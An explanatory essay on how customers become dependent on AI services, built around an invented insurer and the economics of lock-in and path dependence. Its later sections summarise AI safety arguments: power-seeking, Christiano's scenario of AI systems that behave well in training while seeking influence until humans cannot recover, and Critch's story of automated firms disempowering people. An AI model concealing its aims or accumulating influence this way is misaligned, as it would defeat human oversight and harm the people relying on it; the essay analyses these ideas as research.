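# Lock-in and dependence on AI services: influence gained without seeking it

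## What it means to gain influence without seeking it

An AI service is an AI system that a company, called the vendor, controls and offers to customers to perform tasks on request. Examples include a chatbot, a programming interface that other software calls, and an agent that takes on one bounded job. Customers who use a service for long enough tend to arrange their work around it. Undoing this can become so expensive that they keep adapting to the service even where they would rather not. The service then shapes what its customers do without aiming to. Writers on AI disagree about whether this counts as power and whether it is new.

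### An invented insurer

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, an insurer receives 400,000 household and motor claims a year. Forty employees triage them by hand, deciding which go straight to payment, which need an inspector and which look like fraud. The insurer then buys an AI service that reads each claim file and returns an urgency score and a category code.

In the first year, the forty employees check every decision and overrule the service when they disagree with it. If the vendor shut the service down one morning, they would sort that day's claims themselves. They would be slower, but most customers would not notice.

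In year two the insurer's engineers connect other software to the service. One program uses the category codes to estimate how much money the company must set aside for open claims. Another books inspectors in order of urgency, and another passes suspicious files to investigators. To remove the service, the engineers would now have to rework all of these programs. The service has also begun to limit choices that have little to do with triage. Suppose the vendor issues an update that merges the codes for storm damage and flood damage. The insurer reports those two risks separately, so its engineers have to find another way to tell them apart on the vendor's timetable.

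By the third year, the people who did triage by hand have left. A few retired and the others found better jobs, and the managers saw no reason to replace employees who spent most of the day approving the software's scores. The insurer now redesigns its claim form because the service reads certain photographs badly, and asks customers to take their pictures differently. No one at the insurer could triage a week's claims by hand, or say with much confidence whether the scores are any good.

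Influence here means the ability to shape what others do. In year one, the service had a little influence over single claims, whenever an employee went along with a score. A year later, its output format limited what the engineers could build, and by year three its weaknesses determined how customers photographed their cars. Yet the software may still be identical, line for line, to what the insurer bought at the start. Each job begins with a claim file and ends with a score. The software holds no record of the forty employees and gains nothing from their departure. All the change took place at the insurer, where managers made a series of decisions for ordinary reasons, each probably sensible on its own.

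The word "unsought" here describes the service; its vendor may or may not have intended to gain influence. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2004) describes how firms set low introductory prices to win customers who will later find it costly to leave. It also notes that Gillette repeatedly redesigned its razors to stop competitors from selling blades that fitted them. A vendor could similarly change its category codes to make competing services incompatible.

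People often gain influence over each other without seeking it. *Interdependence*, a University of Connecticut page on the psychology of power, gives the example of Mary, who is new in town, and Abe, who already has friends there. If Mary badly wants company, she may go out with Abe even though she does not much like him, and may even offer to pay for his bowling. Abe has power over her, whether or not he knows it, because he has other people to go out with and she does not. Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) had already tied one party's power to the other's dependence. The comparison with the insurer is limited, because Abe could exploit his position once he noticed it, whereas a triage service has no use for such a position.

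### What leaving would cost

The insurer's switching cost is everything it must spend or lose to move from one service to another, including retraining and lost output. Klemperer traces such costs to investments that a customer makes for one seller and would have to repeat for the next, such as learning a software package. For AI services, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists conversation histories, connections to other applications, libraries of prompts (the written instructions that users give a model) and internal tests tuned to one model's behaviour. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds workflows, security processes and staff skills. The programs that the insurer's engineers connected in year two also add to its switching cost.

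Lock-in is the state in which users stay with a technology because leaving costs more than an alternative would gain them. Suppose that in year three the insurer would spend £250,000 on reconnecting its programs to a rival service, £150,000 on running both services side by side for a few months, and £200,000 on the late and mistaken payments that come with any changeover. Its switching cost is £600,000. If the rival charges £300,000 a year less for equally good triage, the insurer saves £900,000 over a three-year contract and ought to move. If the rival is only £100,000 a year cheaper, the saving is £300,000 and the insurer stays put. In general, and leaving interest aside, a user stays when

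S > g × T

where S is the switching cost, g the yearly gain from the alternative and T the number of years for which the user expects to enjoy it. The same insurer with the same switching cost is thus locked in against one offer and free to take another. This is easy to lose sight of when people speak of a product as simply having lock-in. While the inequality holds, the vendor has room to raise its price or let its quality slip. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, call this power over existing customers lucrative, and describe the price wars that firms fight beforehand to get it.

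Removal cost is what the insurer would spend or lose by ending the service, whether or not another AI service replaces it. If a rival service takes over, the removal cost is about the same as the switching cost. If none does, the insurer must again find forty people, while nearly 7,700 new claims arrive every week. At £40,000 each, their wages come to £1.6 million a year, and recruiting and training them costs more. In year one the insurer would have had almost none of these costs, because it still employed the original forty.

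The employees' departure therefore made it much harder to do without AI, but only slightly harder to change vendors. Their skill wasn't specific to one vendor, and a rival's service would run just as well without them. Switching is slightly harder because people who can triage by hand could also judge whether a rival's scores are better.

In the economics of technology, a network effect is a rise in a product's value to each user as more people use it or build for it. Telephones are the standard example, since every new subscriber is one more person to call. Klemperer separates such direct effects from indirect ones, in which a larger body of users attracts more and better complementary products. If most insurers used the same triage service, repair garages might write their invoices to suit its category codes, and each insurer would have another reason to choose it. The insurer in the invented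 case would have become dependent even as the vendor's only customer, because its dependence came entirely from its own decisions.

Multi-homing, the use of several competing services at once, reduces lock-in only if a firm can move work from one service to another. Fradkin (2025) found multi-homing common among applications built on language models. Some firms adopt it to avoid lock-in. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), the bank JPMorgan built its internal AI portal, which serves more than 200,000 employees, expressly so that it could move between outside models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, report that the share of firms using several models has risen while most firms still concentrate their use on one, which they interpret as experimentation. If the insurer sends motor claims to one service and household claims to another,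 it may still be unable to move either stream quickly.

### Depending on a vendor and depending on AI

Supplier dependence is reliance on one vendor's AI service when others exist, while general dependence is reliance on AI services from any vendor. The insurer in year three could have either without the other. If it had a well-tested connection to a rival service, it could change vendors over a weekend but would still have nobody to sort claims by hand. If it had kept its forty employees but written all its software around codes specific to one vendor, changing vendors would be painful, but the employees could still sort claims.

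Much of the evidence about AI markets concerns only supplier dependence. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic policy organisation, counted 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. It also found that a developer's place among those offering the best quality for a given price lasts only a few months. These findings are good news for a customer who wants another vendor, though the same brief lists switching costs and lock-in among the risks in the services that companies build on top of the models. The findings don't show whether a customer could manage without any vendor. If anything, cheap and plentiful AI gives an insurer less reason to keep its triage staff.

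Even supplier dependence is hard to judge from the number of vendors. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a formal model of competition in AI markets, treats a business customer as having a single provider, even in a market with several, because software built around one model's features ties the customer to that model. The paper acknowledges that routing software, which sends each request to whichever model the customer prefers, may loosen this tie over time. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* observes that models from different companies may also run on the same cloud provider or the same make of chip. An insurer with two triage vendors could lose both in one outage if they share a cloud provider.

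*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) comes close to describing general dependence, though it treats the problem as lock-in. It argues that firms using AI to write their own software stop depending on their former software vendors but come to rely on AI providers. It describes this dependence as milder because several providers offer comparable capabilities and the firm keeps its code. That seems right about dependence on a supplier. But being able to switch providers does not mean the firm could still maintain its code if it had to stop using AI.

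### Power as a means to other ends

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns power-seeking, which means acting to gain resources or control because they help achieve a goal. The argument that AI systems would do this is called instrumental convergence, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a leading statement of it in 2012. Money, tools and continued existence are useful for almost any purpose, so systems with very different goals would each have a reason to acquire them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", so a machine sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay in operation until it has finished. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad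 (2026) objects that the thesis conflates two claims, that power would help with many goals and that many agents will therefore pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he does not rob banks, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Showing that an agent would seek some power also would not show that it would seek enough to disempower humanity, which the most alarming versions of the argument require.

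This argument does not apply to the insurer's service, which has no goal that outlasts the claim it is handling and so has nothing for which power would be a means. Unsought influence is the ability to shape what others do that a system acquires without any goal of acquiring it. Proof that a system is indifferent to power therefore would not show how much influence it has. Nor is a service's growing hold on its customers a sign that it has a hidden goal of gaining power.

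"Power" also has different meanings in the two bodies of work, which explains some of the disagreement about AI services. A service with no lasting goals has little power if power is the ability to achieve many goals. But if power comes from other people's lack of alternatives, as with Abe and Mary, then the triage service, or whoever controls it, has a good deal.

### Three views of the insurer's position

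Some writers hold that services without goals gain no power. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI services as delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times, so seeking power would only impede them. Someone who takes this view can grant that the insurer is in an awkward position but add that people put it there and can get it out.

Others see the case as ordinary technology lock-in. They draw on the economics of path dependence, in which the order of early and sometimes accidental events determines a later outcome. They see the power involved as the vendor's market power, and the insurer as little different from a firm that cannot get rid of an old database.

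Some people see dependence on AI as a new kind of power. The best-known version of this view is the gradual disempowerment argument, that people lose control bit by bit as AI takes over the work for which institutions once needed them. People who hold this view emphasize year three. They would say that once the employees have gone, a better deal from another vendor does nothing to restore the insurer's ability to act without AI.

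People on all sides could accept the insurer's story and still disagree about the world, because they expect different answers to some factual questions. One is how much it costs in practice to replace one AI service with another. A high cost would support the comparison with old databases and a low cost would weaken it, but the worry about year three would remain even if the cost were low. Another is how customers recovered when vendors withdrew services, as they sometimes have. If a customer resumed work with a rival's service, that shows it did not depend much on the vendor, but not whether it could have managed without AI.

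Another question is whether institutions could go back to working without AI, at what cost and after how long. The insurer's removal cost was calculated on the assumption that forty trained people were available for hire. If every insurer has let its triage staff go, they may not be, and one company's ability to go back then depends on what its competitors did years earlier. People who see ordinary lock-in expect that going back will be possible at some price, as it generally has been with older technologies, while those who see a new kind of power expect it to become impossible for some institutions.

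The remaining question is whether selection entrenches AI services on any scale. Customers can easily drop a service that nothing else relies on, but they keep one that would be painful to remove. After some years, the services still in use might therefore be the ones most deeply embedded in their customers' work, even if no vendor or service was aiming for that. The answer matters most to the view that services without goals gain no power, since selection could produce the same entrenchment that a power-seeking system would try to bring about.

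## The view that this is ordinary technology lock-in

On this view, nothing sets AI services apart from earlier technologies that produced lock-in. Economists have studied cases like the insurer's since the 1980s, using keyboards, railways and video recorders as examples. One keyboard layout has shaped what typists learn and what manufacturers build for more than a century, though a layout has no goals. Anyone who thinks AI services are a new case therefore has to explain what makes them different.

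### How QWERTY won

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why computers still had a key layout that nothing in their engineering required. His answer starts in 1867, when Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a writing machine. Its typebars, the arms that carried the letters, hit the paper from below, where the typist could not see the result. If she typed quickly, the bars jammed, and one letter might repeat along the line before she noticed. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to make jams rarer. In 1873 the gunmaker Remington took on production. Its mechanics moved the R into the top row so that salesmen could quickly type the brand name, TYPE WRITER, using only that row.

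QWERTY's position was weak at first. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Inventors soon found ways to avoid jams, including designs without typebars. Two successful makes, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, came with a more sensible layout known as the Ideal, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, as the mechanical reason for QWERTY was disappearing, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer it too, and it became the standard.

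David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and suited Remington's layout from the start. It gave the industry three features that he considers crucial. The first is technical interrelatedness, meaning that the parts of a system are worth more when they match. An employer got more out of a typewriter if trained typists knew its layout, and a typist got more out of her training if many employers owned matching machines. Railways had this feature too. According to *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, new lines nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they joined, even where engineers preferred another. The second feature is economies of scale, since a typing system cost its users less as more of them adopted it. The third is what David calls the quasi-irreversibility of investment. Typists were expensive to retrain, but keys were cheap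 to rearrange, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

QWERTY tied typists to a layout rather than to Remington, because employers could soon buy that layout from competing manufacturers. Similarly, if rival vendors learned to return the same category codes, the insurer could change vendors fairly easily but would still have to organise its work around the codes.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

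David conceded that one story could not establish how much of the economy works this way. The economist W. Brian Arthur supplied a general mechanism, first in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In By Historical Events* (1989), the version that most people cite. He assumes increasing returns to adoption, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Aircraft designers, for example, learn from planes already in service and build better ones.

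In the model, technologies A and B compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, each when its old equipment wears out, and each has to choose A or B on the spot and then keep it. Half of them are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who naturally prefer B. They arrive in random order, and their payoffs are as follows:

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
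| R-type | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| S-type | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already adopted each technology, and r and s measure how much each adopter adds to that technology's value. The other terms are natural preferences, with a_R greater than b_R and b_S greater than a_S.

Suppose that R-types value A at 10 and B at 8, that S-types value them the other way round, and that each past adopter adds 0.1. An arriving R-type will go against its natural preference and choose B only if

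8 + 0.1 × n_B > 10 + 0.1 × n_A

which means that B must lead by more than 20 adopters. By the same reasoning, an S-type will choose A only if A leads by more than 20. Until then everyone follows their natural preference, and we can assume that they also do so when the payoffs are equal. A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, with equal chances, like a gambler's winnings on repeated coin tosses. Once either technology is 21 ahead, even the people who naturally prefer its rival choose it, and the lead can only grow.

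This takes 21 × 21 = 441 adopters on average. (*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a later restatement, has people choose at random when the payoffs are equal, which would lower the average to about 414.) Each technology starts with an even chance of winning. If A gets 7 ahead, its chance rises to 28 in 42, or two in three, so a few random early sales can matter a good deal. Someone who knew everybody's preferences in advance could predict that one technology would take the market, but not which one.

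Preferences still affect which technology wins, and chance matters less as one group's preference gets stronger. If R-types valued A at 12 instead of 10, they would hold out until B led by more than 40, and A would win with probability 41/62, or about two in three.

Arthur calls the result lock-in, meaning that every newcomer now makes the same choice. The insurer's lock-in is instead the cost of leaving a service it has already adopted. The insurer would face that cost even if the market were still evenly divided.

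A government that prefers the losing technology has to act early. When A is 21 ahead, an S-type gains only 0.1 by choosing A over B, so a subsidy slightly above 0.1 would bring S-types back to B. When A is 121 ahead, the subsidy has to exceed 10.1. Arthur concludes that small taxes and subsidies, the usual tools of economic policy, stop working once the market has tipped.

The winner may also be the worse technology. Neither is better overall in the example above, but Arthur gives another in which the first adopter would get 10 from A and 4 from B. B's payoff rises faster with adoption, and would be higher than A's if each had more than thirty adopters. But each new adopter picks A because its current payoff is higher, so B never gets enough adopters to become the better choice.

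This kind of lock-in depends entirely on increasing returns. Hydroelectric power, for example, has diminishing returns because it gets more expensive as engineers use up the good dam sites. When returns diminish, new adopters turn to whichever technology has fallen behind, and the market settles at an even split. Arthur also notes that two technologies can share a market if returns rise at first and then level off.

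He thinks that, more often than a random contest between equals, people adopt a technology for good reasons, their other equipment and habits develop around it, and then conditions change. His examples are the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of Britain's railways. The insurer's case is much closer to this pattern, because it bought a sensible product and then built three programs around its output.

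### Network effects and introductory prices

Arthur's adopters look only at past choices, but people also consider what others will choose next. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro published a standard analysis of such markets in 1985. Suppose two incompatible file formats are each worth £5 to a user, plus 1p for every other person who uses the same one. If buyers expect 900 people to use the first format and 100 to use the second, they will value them at £14 and £6, and will buy the first even if it costs £7 more. If they had expected the opposite, they would have bought the second, and that expectation would also have proved correct. David thought that such expectations magnified QWERTY's small early lead. Arthur also found that a market can be more likely to become locked in when adopters rationally anticipate each other's choices.

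Switching costs don't depend on such a crowd. Klemperer, and later Farrell and Klemperer, analysed how these costs affect prices over time. A two-year example shows the main result. Suppose two vendors offer equally good triage, and serving the insurer costs either of them £300,000 a year. After one year of use, the insurer would have to spend £200,000 to change vendors. In the second and final year, the rival will not charge less than its cost of £300,000, so switching would cost the insurer at least £500,000 in total. The current vendor can therefore charge just under £500,000.

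Both vendors expect this, and each wants to collect the extra £200,000 in year two, so they undercut each other in year one until the price reaches £100,000. The year-one discount offsets all of the extra charge in year two, so, ignoring interest, the insurer pays £600,000 over the two years, exactly what the service costs to provide.

The insurer comes out even only because two vendors competed for it at the start. If only one had had a usable product in year one, that vendor would not have needed to offer the discount, and could still have charged £500,000 in year two if the rival had arrived by then. An insurer that mistook £100,000 for the normal price would also be surprised by the increase when it drew up its second budget.

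The vendor does all of this on purpose. Its managers accept a £200,000 loss in year one because they expect to make it back from a customer who can't easily leave. The triage software processes claim files the same way at either price. People who regard the case as ordinary lock-in would say that sellers have always had this kind of power over customers who find it hard to leave.

### Liebowitz and Margolis against lock-in

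Some economists doubt that markets often get stuck with bad technologies. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis disputed the history of QWERTY, an example they later called "highly problematic". The strength of the example depends largely on whether the rival layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932 is better. David relied on the speed records of its devotees, Apple's advertising, which promised typing 20 to 40% faster, and US Navy experiments from the 1940s. The Navy reported that retraining typists paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

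But if that is true, I find it hard to see how anybody was locked in. Retraining would have cost very little compared with the gain to anyone who expected to type for even a year. David answers that employers had little reason to pay for it, because a typist could take her new skill to another firm, and he notes that the Navy, not an ordinary business, ran the experiment. Yet on the Navy's figures, an employer needed to keep her for only ten working days to break even. By the 1980s the Apple IIc had a built-in switch that changed its keyboard to Dvorak's layout, and David himself doubted that many people would use it. Either the advantage was much smaller than the Navy reported, or people had reasons for staying with QWERTY that had little to do with cost. In both cases, QWERTY is poor evidence that people pass up large and well-known gains because they are locked in.

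Video recorders are the other stock example. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis argue that VHS overcame the early lead of Sony's Betamax because buyers wanted longer recordings, though people often say that Betamax was better and lost by bad luck. By their account, Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Its engineers had chosen a paperback-sized cassette that held one hour of tape, while the makers of VHS chose a larger one that held two. When Sony reached two hours, VHS reached four, enough for a football game. The machines were otherwise nearly identical. The American firm RCA put VHS on sale in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax.

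This removes a favourite example of a bad technology winning, but it doesn't refute Arthur's model, in which a lead can vanish before the market tips. The restatement of that model still cites both VHS and QWERTY as inferior technologies that won.

The 1995 paper's more lasting contribution is its distinction between three degrees of path dependence. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who starts parting their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing by it. Second-degree path dependence leads to an outcome that people regret, although they chose well given what they knew. The choice of VHS would have been an example if Betamax had later turned out to be far better than anyone could have foreseen. In third-degree path dependence, people knew of a better and feasible alternative but failed to take it, so the mistake could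 have been avoided or could still be corrected.

Liebowitz and Margolis hold that only third-degree path dependence is a market failure, and that writers make it seem plausible by giving evidence for the weaker degrees. In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), a popular version of their case, they grant that the past influences the future but object to the claim that it binds people to choices that no longer make sense. David's paper is open to this criticism because it defines path dependence without mentioning inefficiency, then concludes that the industry standardised on "the wrong system".

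They also think that third-degree cases need odd conditions. In Arthur's example, A has a payoff of 10 at first and B has a payoff of 4, but B is better after thirty adoptions. If nobody knows that B will improve, they argue, no one has made an avoidable mistake. If everybody knows, and everybody's payoff depends on the final number of users, each person can see that B will have a higher payoff and choose it. But knowing the payoffs is enough only if people also trust each other to act on them. If everyone expects everyone else to choose A, then choosing A is sensible, since a lone adopter of B gets only 4.

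Liebowitz and Margolis's best argument is about ownership. Arthur assumed that nobody owns A or B, so nobody can set their prices strategically. Someone who owned B could pay the first thirty adopters to choose it and recover the money from later adopters. The owner of A could do the same, but if B is worth more in the long run, B's owner can afford to spend more. Owners may not collect all of the benefit, but Liebowitz and Margolis reply that the owner of the better technology has room for error.

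AI services do have owners, so the argument applies to them. It offers a kinder interpretation of low introductory prices, as a way for a good but unfamiliar service to get started. But a customer can't distinguish this from the strategy in the two-year example. If the insurer's switching cost were £300,000 instead of £200,000, competing vendors would bid the first-year price down to nothing, although the service was no better. A deep discount shows that a vendor expects to earn a lot from its customers later, which may be because the service is good or because it is hard to leave.

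### The replies

In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), David objected that the sceptics had distorted his concept. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, he argued that the policies that follow from path dependence are usually quite different from those critics suppose. He also suggested that economists resist historical explanation because they have committed so much to other methods, which would make their own discipline a case of lock-in.

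David has a point about the concept, because the definition in his 1985 paper requires only that remote and perhaps accidental events have an important influence on the outcome. A market can meet that definition and still serve everybody well, so showing that VHS was a good product does not show that history played no part in its victory. But this defence does not support his further claim that QWERTY was the wrong system, for which he needed evidence about keyboards.

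*QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a web notebook on the debate, is ruder about the sceptics, accusing some people of "an unnatural affection for market allocation". It argues that staying with an old technology can be a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing alone, even when it is not Pareto-efficient, meaning that another outcome would leave some people better off and nobody worse off.

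Suppose ten insurers use the same vendor's category codes, and the garages that repair their customers' cars write invoices to match. Moving to a better set of codes would cost each insurer £50,000. An insurer that moved alone would save only £30,000, because most garages would keep using the old codes. If all ten moved, each would save £90,000. No insurer has a reason to go first, so together they forgo a net saving of £400,000.

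Liebowitz and Margolis accept that such cases are possible, but they ask whether anyone could arrange the move for less than it is worth. The insurers are making a third-degree error if a trade association could do it for £100,000, but not if it would cost £500,000. That is reasonable as accounting, but it makes their position hard to test. An observer who sees the insurers stay put can always suppose that the arrangement would have cost too much. Third-degree errors would then seem rare whether or not they were, unless someone found out what the arrangement would have cost.

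### Which AI cases would be mistakes

Suppose an insurer tosses a coin to choose between two equally good triage services, builds its software around the winner, and stays for ten years because switching would be a nuisance. Nobody has lost anything, because the services were equally good and the insurer knew about the nuisance when it chose. This is called first-degree path dependence.

Second-degree cases are probably common with AI. An insurer that signed up with the best service in January may find a much better one in June, just after its engineers finish connecting the old one. The OECD's finding that developers keep a leading position for only a few months suggests that many customers will feel this regret. But they could hardly have waited for the pace of improvement to slow, and waiting would have had its own disadvantages.

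For a third-degree case, someone must have known better at the time. The ten insurers and their garages are one example, if the trade association can do its job cheaply. Another would be a firm whose engineers told managers that, for £20,000, they could write the software to work with any vendor's codes. The managers refused because the money would come out of this year's budget and the savings would appear in someone else's. If they expected a later move to cost £200,000, they made an avoidable mistake, even without a network effect, and an owner with a longer horizon would have corrected it.

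The loss of the insurer's forty employees is harder to classify. If the managers weighed the cost of rehiring them and judged correctly that they would never need to, the loss was first-degree. If the vendor's service later deteriorated for reasons nobody could have foreseen, it was second-degree. Each insurer that lets its staff go also makes trained people slightly harder for the others to find, without having to pay for it. If the insurers knew this and could have shared the cost of keeping some people in training, the loss was third-degree.

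The degrees measure whether anyone made a mistake, not how much influence a vendor gains. The insurer that tossed a coin may have to adapt to its vendor's codes just as much as one that chose foolishly. Liebowitz and Margolis were defending markets against a charge of inefficiency, and even if they were entirely right, dependence on AI services could still be substantial.

### Models of lock-in to AI vendors

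Burnat and Davidson (2026) apply this economics directly to AI in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, where they study how lock-in affects safety. In their model, a vendor decides how far to open its service to inspection and how much to spend on preventing harm. A customer adopts the service and then decides how closely to monitor it. Monitoring is worthwhile only if the customer can use the evidence, for instance to win compensation or make a credible threat to leave. A switching cost of s divides the value of this recourse by 1 + s.

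As s rises, the customer monitors less. The regulator then gets less evidence of harm and imposes fewer penalties, so the vendor spends less on prevention. The vendor still meets visible requirements, such as documentation, because it cannot sell without doing so. Burnat and Davidson call this combination proxy compliance.

In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing to prevent it. With the switching cost s at 9 and no independent audits, it is 37%. Reducing s to 1, by making it easier to change vendors, lowers the chance to 27%, and adding independent audits as well lowers it to zero. By their formula, even an infinite switching cost would raise the chance of harm only to about 42%. These figures come from assumed values, not estimates of any real market, but they show how much of the result depends on lock-in. Weak enforcement causes most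 of the harm in the example and lock-in makes it worse, which is how Burnat and Davidson describe the role of lock-in.

*The Inference Bottleneck* is about a vendor that sells both access to its AI model and its own application, so the developers who buy access are also its competitors. If the vendor gives them slower responses or fewer features, its application gains users, but some developers leave and it loses their fees. In the paper's economic model, the quality gap between the vendor's application and theirs grows with the vendor's profit margin on its application and shrinks as developers become more willing to leave. High switching costs would make them less willing to leave, so this kind of discrimination would be more profitable.

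These models support the view that AI is an ordinary case, because they describe how an AI vendor might treat its customers without needing a new concept of power. Neither is evidence that AI vendors actually have much of a hold on their customers. Burnat and Davidson choose a value for s, and *The Inference Bottleneck* likewise assumes how ready developers are to leave. The outcome depends on actual switching costs, which have to be measured. Both models also assume a vendor that acts strategically. They therefore describe influence that companies seek through a service, and apply less well to an insurer whose vendor only sends the same invoice every year.

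### How well the theory fits AI services

The theory of switching costs fits the insurer's case well, as do David's conditions of technical interrelatedness and investment that is hard to reverse. Arthur's model fits less closely because it requires adopters to benefit when others make the same choice.

It is not obvious that AI services become more useful to each customer as others adopt them. A triage service can read claim files perfectly well with only one insurer as a customer. There may be indirect benefits, such as more software that connects to a popular model, more job applicants who have used it, and more online advice about how to get good results. If these benefits are small, the market in the model takes much longer to tip. Suppose that each past adopter adds 0.001 to the payoff instead of 0.1. One technology must then get 2,001 adopters ahead before the market tips, which takes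 about 4 million adopters on average instead of 441. Most markets for business software have too few customers to reach that point.

A popular service might also improve because its vendor learns from its users. In *Beyond Private or Public*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) model a market for language models in which a larger user base gives a company more data, which it uses to improve its product. They regard this feedback loop as a main cause of path dependence, but they assume it and don't test it. The data they collect are about how open various models are. They also allow for congestion, which would have the opposite effect.

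Arthur's contest has the same two technologies from start to finish, whereas AI companies constantly replace theirs. Zhang and Zhang warn of lasting lock-in to inferior technology, but also say that rapid progress prevents any company from achieving stable dominance. Both could be true under Arthur's numbers. Suppose A has just reached a lead of 21 when the makers of B release a version that everybody values 3 points more highly. S-types return to B at once, and the market is open again. B would become the favourite, with a five in seven chance of winning. But if A had been more than 50 ahead, the new version would have changed nobody's choice. Progress can reopen a market when it is fast relative to the leader's accumulated advantages.

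Two of Arthur's other assumptions fit typewriters better than AI services. He assumes that adopters choose once and keep what they bought. AI customers are freer than that, because a firm that pays by the month can reconsider, or use several services at the same time, as many do. Arthur also assumes that the product stays the same after it is bought. An AI vendor can change the service after customers have come to rely on it, which leaves them more exposed than Arthur's adopters, as when the insurer's vendor merged its codes for storms and floods.

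Arthur also assumes that adopters cannot do without working equipment, so each must take either A or B. This assumption matters more for the question of whether AI adds anything new, because it means the model can describe supplier dependence but not general dependence. If A and B are two vendors' triage services, the model cannot represent an insurer that would like to use neither.

People who hold the ordinary view can repair this by adding a technology C, forty employees reading claim files. C may also have increasing returns, since trained staff are easier to find when many insurers employ them. The whole industry could then tip away from C, as typists did from the Ideal keyboard. While C remains available, its cost limits what all AI vendors together can charge the insurer to £1.6 million a year in wages, plus the cost of recruiting and training. On this version, general dependence is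 lock-in to AI as a technology. This version fails if at some point no amount of money could bring C back in time to be useful.

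## The view that dependence on AI is a new kind of power

The insurer that let its triage staff go can hire new people at some price, if enough people still know the work. Some researchers doubt that firms, governments and whole economies will always be able to go back to human workers in this way. They argue that people have kept some control over institutions because the institutions could not run without them, and that people lose this control as AI services take over the work, whether or not any service was aiming for it.

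### Christiano's two kinds of failure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes two ways in which people might lose control of their future. The first is that institutions will drift towards easily measured goals, which he expects because machine learning makes those goals much easier to pursue. A campaign can learn by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it can count the results, but it can't learn in the same way whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Similarly, a police force can reduce reported crime by making people less willing to report it, without preventing any crime.

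For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. Christiano expects this to get harder as institutions become more complex, until people also leave the corrections to systems that optimise a simple measure. Suppose the insurer's vendor tunes the triage service to reduce complaints, and the service starts to favour customers who complain readily and delay the claims of those who don't. To check for such problems, the insurer buys a second service, which it judges by how few customers appeal. Neither service seeks control of the insurer. But the numbers of complaints and appeals now determine how the insurer treats its customers, even though nobody there would have said the company's purpose was to reduce either.

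The second part of Christiano's post is about systems that do seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence would have good reason to perform well until it could gain more influence another way. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. He worries because influence would be useful for many different goals. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to pursue influence well. In his worst case, these systems behave well until society could no longer recover from many of them failing together.

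That second argument is about power-seeking, and it hardly applies to a triage service with no goal beyond the current claim. The first part does describe unsought influence, but it is less obviously new. Christiano grants that its early stages would look much like corporate lobbying, or like the usual difficulty of getting agents to serve their employers. He also expects reasonable people to disagree about whether the purposes AI systems pursue are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

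### Critch's agent-agnostic processes

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, focuses less on any one system's goals. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Whoever is at the front chooses the route, but it doesn't much matter who that is. It may be easier to change the whole group's mind about going to the restaurant than to persuade one person alone not to go.

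Critch's main story is about what he calls the Production Web. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies make deals fastest, so they trade more and more with each other, and eventually they can operate without human workers or outside suppliers. They also sell people cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do any harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The companies then use up the farmland and water that people need to live.

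He retells the story with the roles changed. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. The ending stays the same because competition works as a control loop, in which any company that slows down loses business to one that doesn't.

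In Arthur's model too, every newcomer chooses the leading technology once its lead is large enough. Critch adds that people themselves may be the slower technology that loses.

The pressure depends on how much work AI can do, and it is weak in the insurer's case. The forty employees cost £1.6 million a year. If the AI service costs £300,000, an insurer that keeps its employees pays £1.3 million more, or £3.25 for each of its 400,000 claims. It could add that to its premiums and probably lose few customers. But if AI could do nearly all the company's work at a fifth of the cost, an insurer that kept its staff could not come close to its rivals' prices. Critch's stories assume AI that can do this.

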